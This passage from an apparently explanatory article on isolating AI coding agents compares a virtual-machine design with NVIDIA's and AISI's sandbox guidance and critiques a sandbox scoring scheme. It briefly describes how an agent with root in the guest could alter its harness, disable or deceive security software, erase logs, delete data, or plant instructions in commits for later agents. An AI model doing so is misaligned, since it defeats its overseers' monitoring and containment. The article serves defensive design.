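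Protecting against a failure in the host's kernel requires a layer that does not depend on that kernel. The cheapest such layer is a spare or rented computer that holds only the current project. This seems excessive for ordinary coding but sensible for an agent that looks for security flaws. AI Engineer, an education site, recommends planning for failed isolation by leaving no long-lived credentials on the machine and restricting what the host can reach.

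### How the design compares with NVIDIA's controls

NVIDIA's red team divides its advice into three required controls and six recommended ones. The worked design meets most of them.

| NVIDIA's control | Status | In the worked design |
|---|---|---|
| Limit outgoing connections to known destinations | Required | The firewall and proxy on the host |
| Block writes outside the project | Required | The guest cannot write to any host folder |
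| Block writes to agents' configuration files | Required | Partly met; the host check holds back such changes, but the agent can edit its own copies |
| Block reads outside the project | Recommended | The guest sees one host folder |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Partly met; the harness is inside, but the developer's editor is on the host |
| Separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's | Recommended | The virtual machine |
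| Ask for approval every time an action would break the isolation rules | Recommended | The agent cannot request exceptions |
| Supply only the secrets a task needs, preferably out of the agent's direct reach | Recommended | The proxy inserts the model key |
| Clear the sandbox regularly | Recommended | The developer deletes it after each task |

The design only partly meets the configuration control because an agent with root in the guest can always change a harness that runs there. The design can only keep those changes from affecting the host or later sessions.

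A company can apply the required controls to many laptops without virtual machines. For strict separation, however, a separate kernel and a limit on what the agent can read must be added to the required controls. An agent that can read the whole home folder has access to far more than the developer meant to share.

### AISI's toolkit and the seven-layer score

AISI's toolkit, released in August 2025, combines the Docker, Kubernetes and virtual machine options described earlier with a protocol for choosing between them. The protocol separates three questions: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the host, and what the model can reach over the network. The host needs strong protection from a model being tested for hacking skill, but may need little from one that only answers questions.

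The protocol has no separate category for credentials, perhaps because a test environment can usually do without real ones. The developer in the example has real keys on the same laptop, so the design must account for them.

georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, the scoring scheme mentioned earlier, grades compute isolation, resource limits, files, the network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and records of what it did. Each layer gets a score of 0 to 4 for strength and 0 to 3 for how finely an operator can adjust it. E2B, a cloud service that runs agents in Firecracker microVMs, gets 4 for the strength of its compute isolation but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can read secrets from environment variables. A buyer comparing these scores can quickly see that credential handling needs fixing.

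Under the rules in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, the worked design would probably score 4 for compute isolation, resource limits and credentials. Its network score would be 2 or 3, because a filtering proxy scores lower than having no network. The design does not control actions within the guest, so an agent could delete the test database. The developer can accept that risk because the data is invented.

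The scores can be misleading. The rules cap any boundary with an escape hatch at 1, yet georgebuilds gives Claude Code's local sandbox 3 for compute isolation, although by default the agent can ask to run a command outside it. The scheme also combines two products by taking the higher score at each layer, so adding a product that hides keys can raise the score without protecting them if the other product still places them in the agent's environment. The rules give 4 to isolation by processor virtualisation, so QEMU and Firecracker would probably get the same score even though only Firecracker held in the Trail of Bits test.

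The scheme's creator, George Fahmy, also has a commercial interest. He founded Stakpak, according to his Sessionize speaker profile, and his first example of combining products uses Stakpak's Warden to fill E2B's gaps. The TechRadar article describing the scheme is by the chief executive of Coder, another vendor, but his criticisms are still useful. He notes that most of the scores come from documentation instead of hands-on tests, and that the scheme has no layer for what happens after containment fails. When he tried to score the OpenAI sandbox from public statements, he found too little information for most layers.

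### Lost convenience

The developer has to fetch commits to see the agent's edits, instead of watching them appear in the editor. Every new outside service needs a change on the host. Builds may run somewhat slower, and each new machine has to download its packages again unless the image includes them.

Commit signing can lead people to make exceptions to an agent's isolation. Apache Magpie's documentation reports that signed Git commits fail in Claude Code's Linux sandbox even after the user allows access to the folders for keys and sockets. The worked design needs no such exception because the developer, who has to review the commits anyway, does all the signing.

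If the virtual machine does not start, the developer has no agent to help repair it. Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop onto the host partly to avoid this problem. A developer who works alone can usually tolerate an occasional failure, but a company with thousands of less technical users may not be able to.

### State that outlasts the task

A disposable virtual machine still has to be deleted. According to Docker's *Architecture*, everything inside one of its sandboxes, including installed packages, container images and the agent's history, remains until the user removes the sandbox. Keeping these contents saves time in the next session, but it also preserves anything an attacker planted, along with code and secrets from earlier work.

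NVIDIA gives the example of rebuilding virtual machines weekly. That clears out old material, but it would not have interrupted any of the escapes in the Trail of Bits test. Deleting the machine after every task is safer and takes little extra work if the image already contains the project's usual packages. The developer should build that image from a reviewed list, because a snapshot of a used machine could include the agent's hidden changes.

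Some state has to survive for the agent's work to be useful. The agent's commits return to the host, and they may include notes or instructions that the next agent will read. Anthropic expects attackers to use such files more, since an instruction planted in one takes effect every time an agent loads it.

### Security software that cannot see inside

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors a computer's processes and files for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked why this software could not monitor the agent's activity. Anthropic explains that the virtual machine's isolation also keeps out the host's security software, which detects only a single process and cannot inspect what happens inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

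A company could install a second copy of its security software in the guest. That would help against ordinary malware and careless agents, but an agent with guest root could switch the software off or feed it false information. The software would also need to connect to the company's servers, so the proxy would have to allow another destination.

The host can keep records that the guest cannot alter. The proxy can log each request, and the launcher can log when a machine starts, stops or crashes. The company's security software can watch the host account that runs the monitor, which should never open the developer's files or start a shell. These records would show an unusual upload or a sign of escape, but not which command in the guest caused it. For a developer with one project, these records are probably enough. A company that must reconstruct every command would also have to send the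 guest's own logs to the host as they are written, so that an agent that later gains root cannot erase earlier entries.
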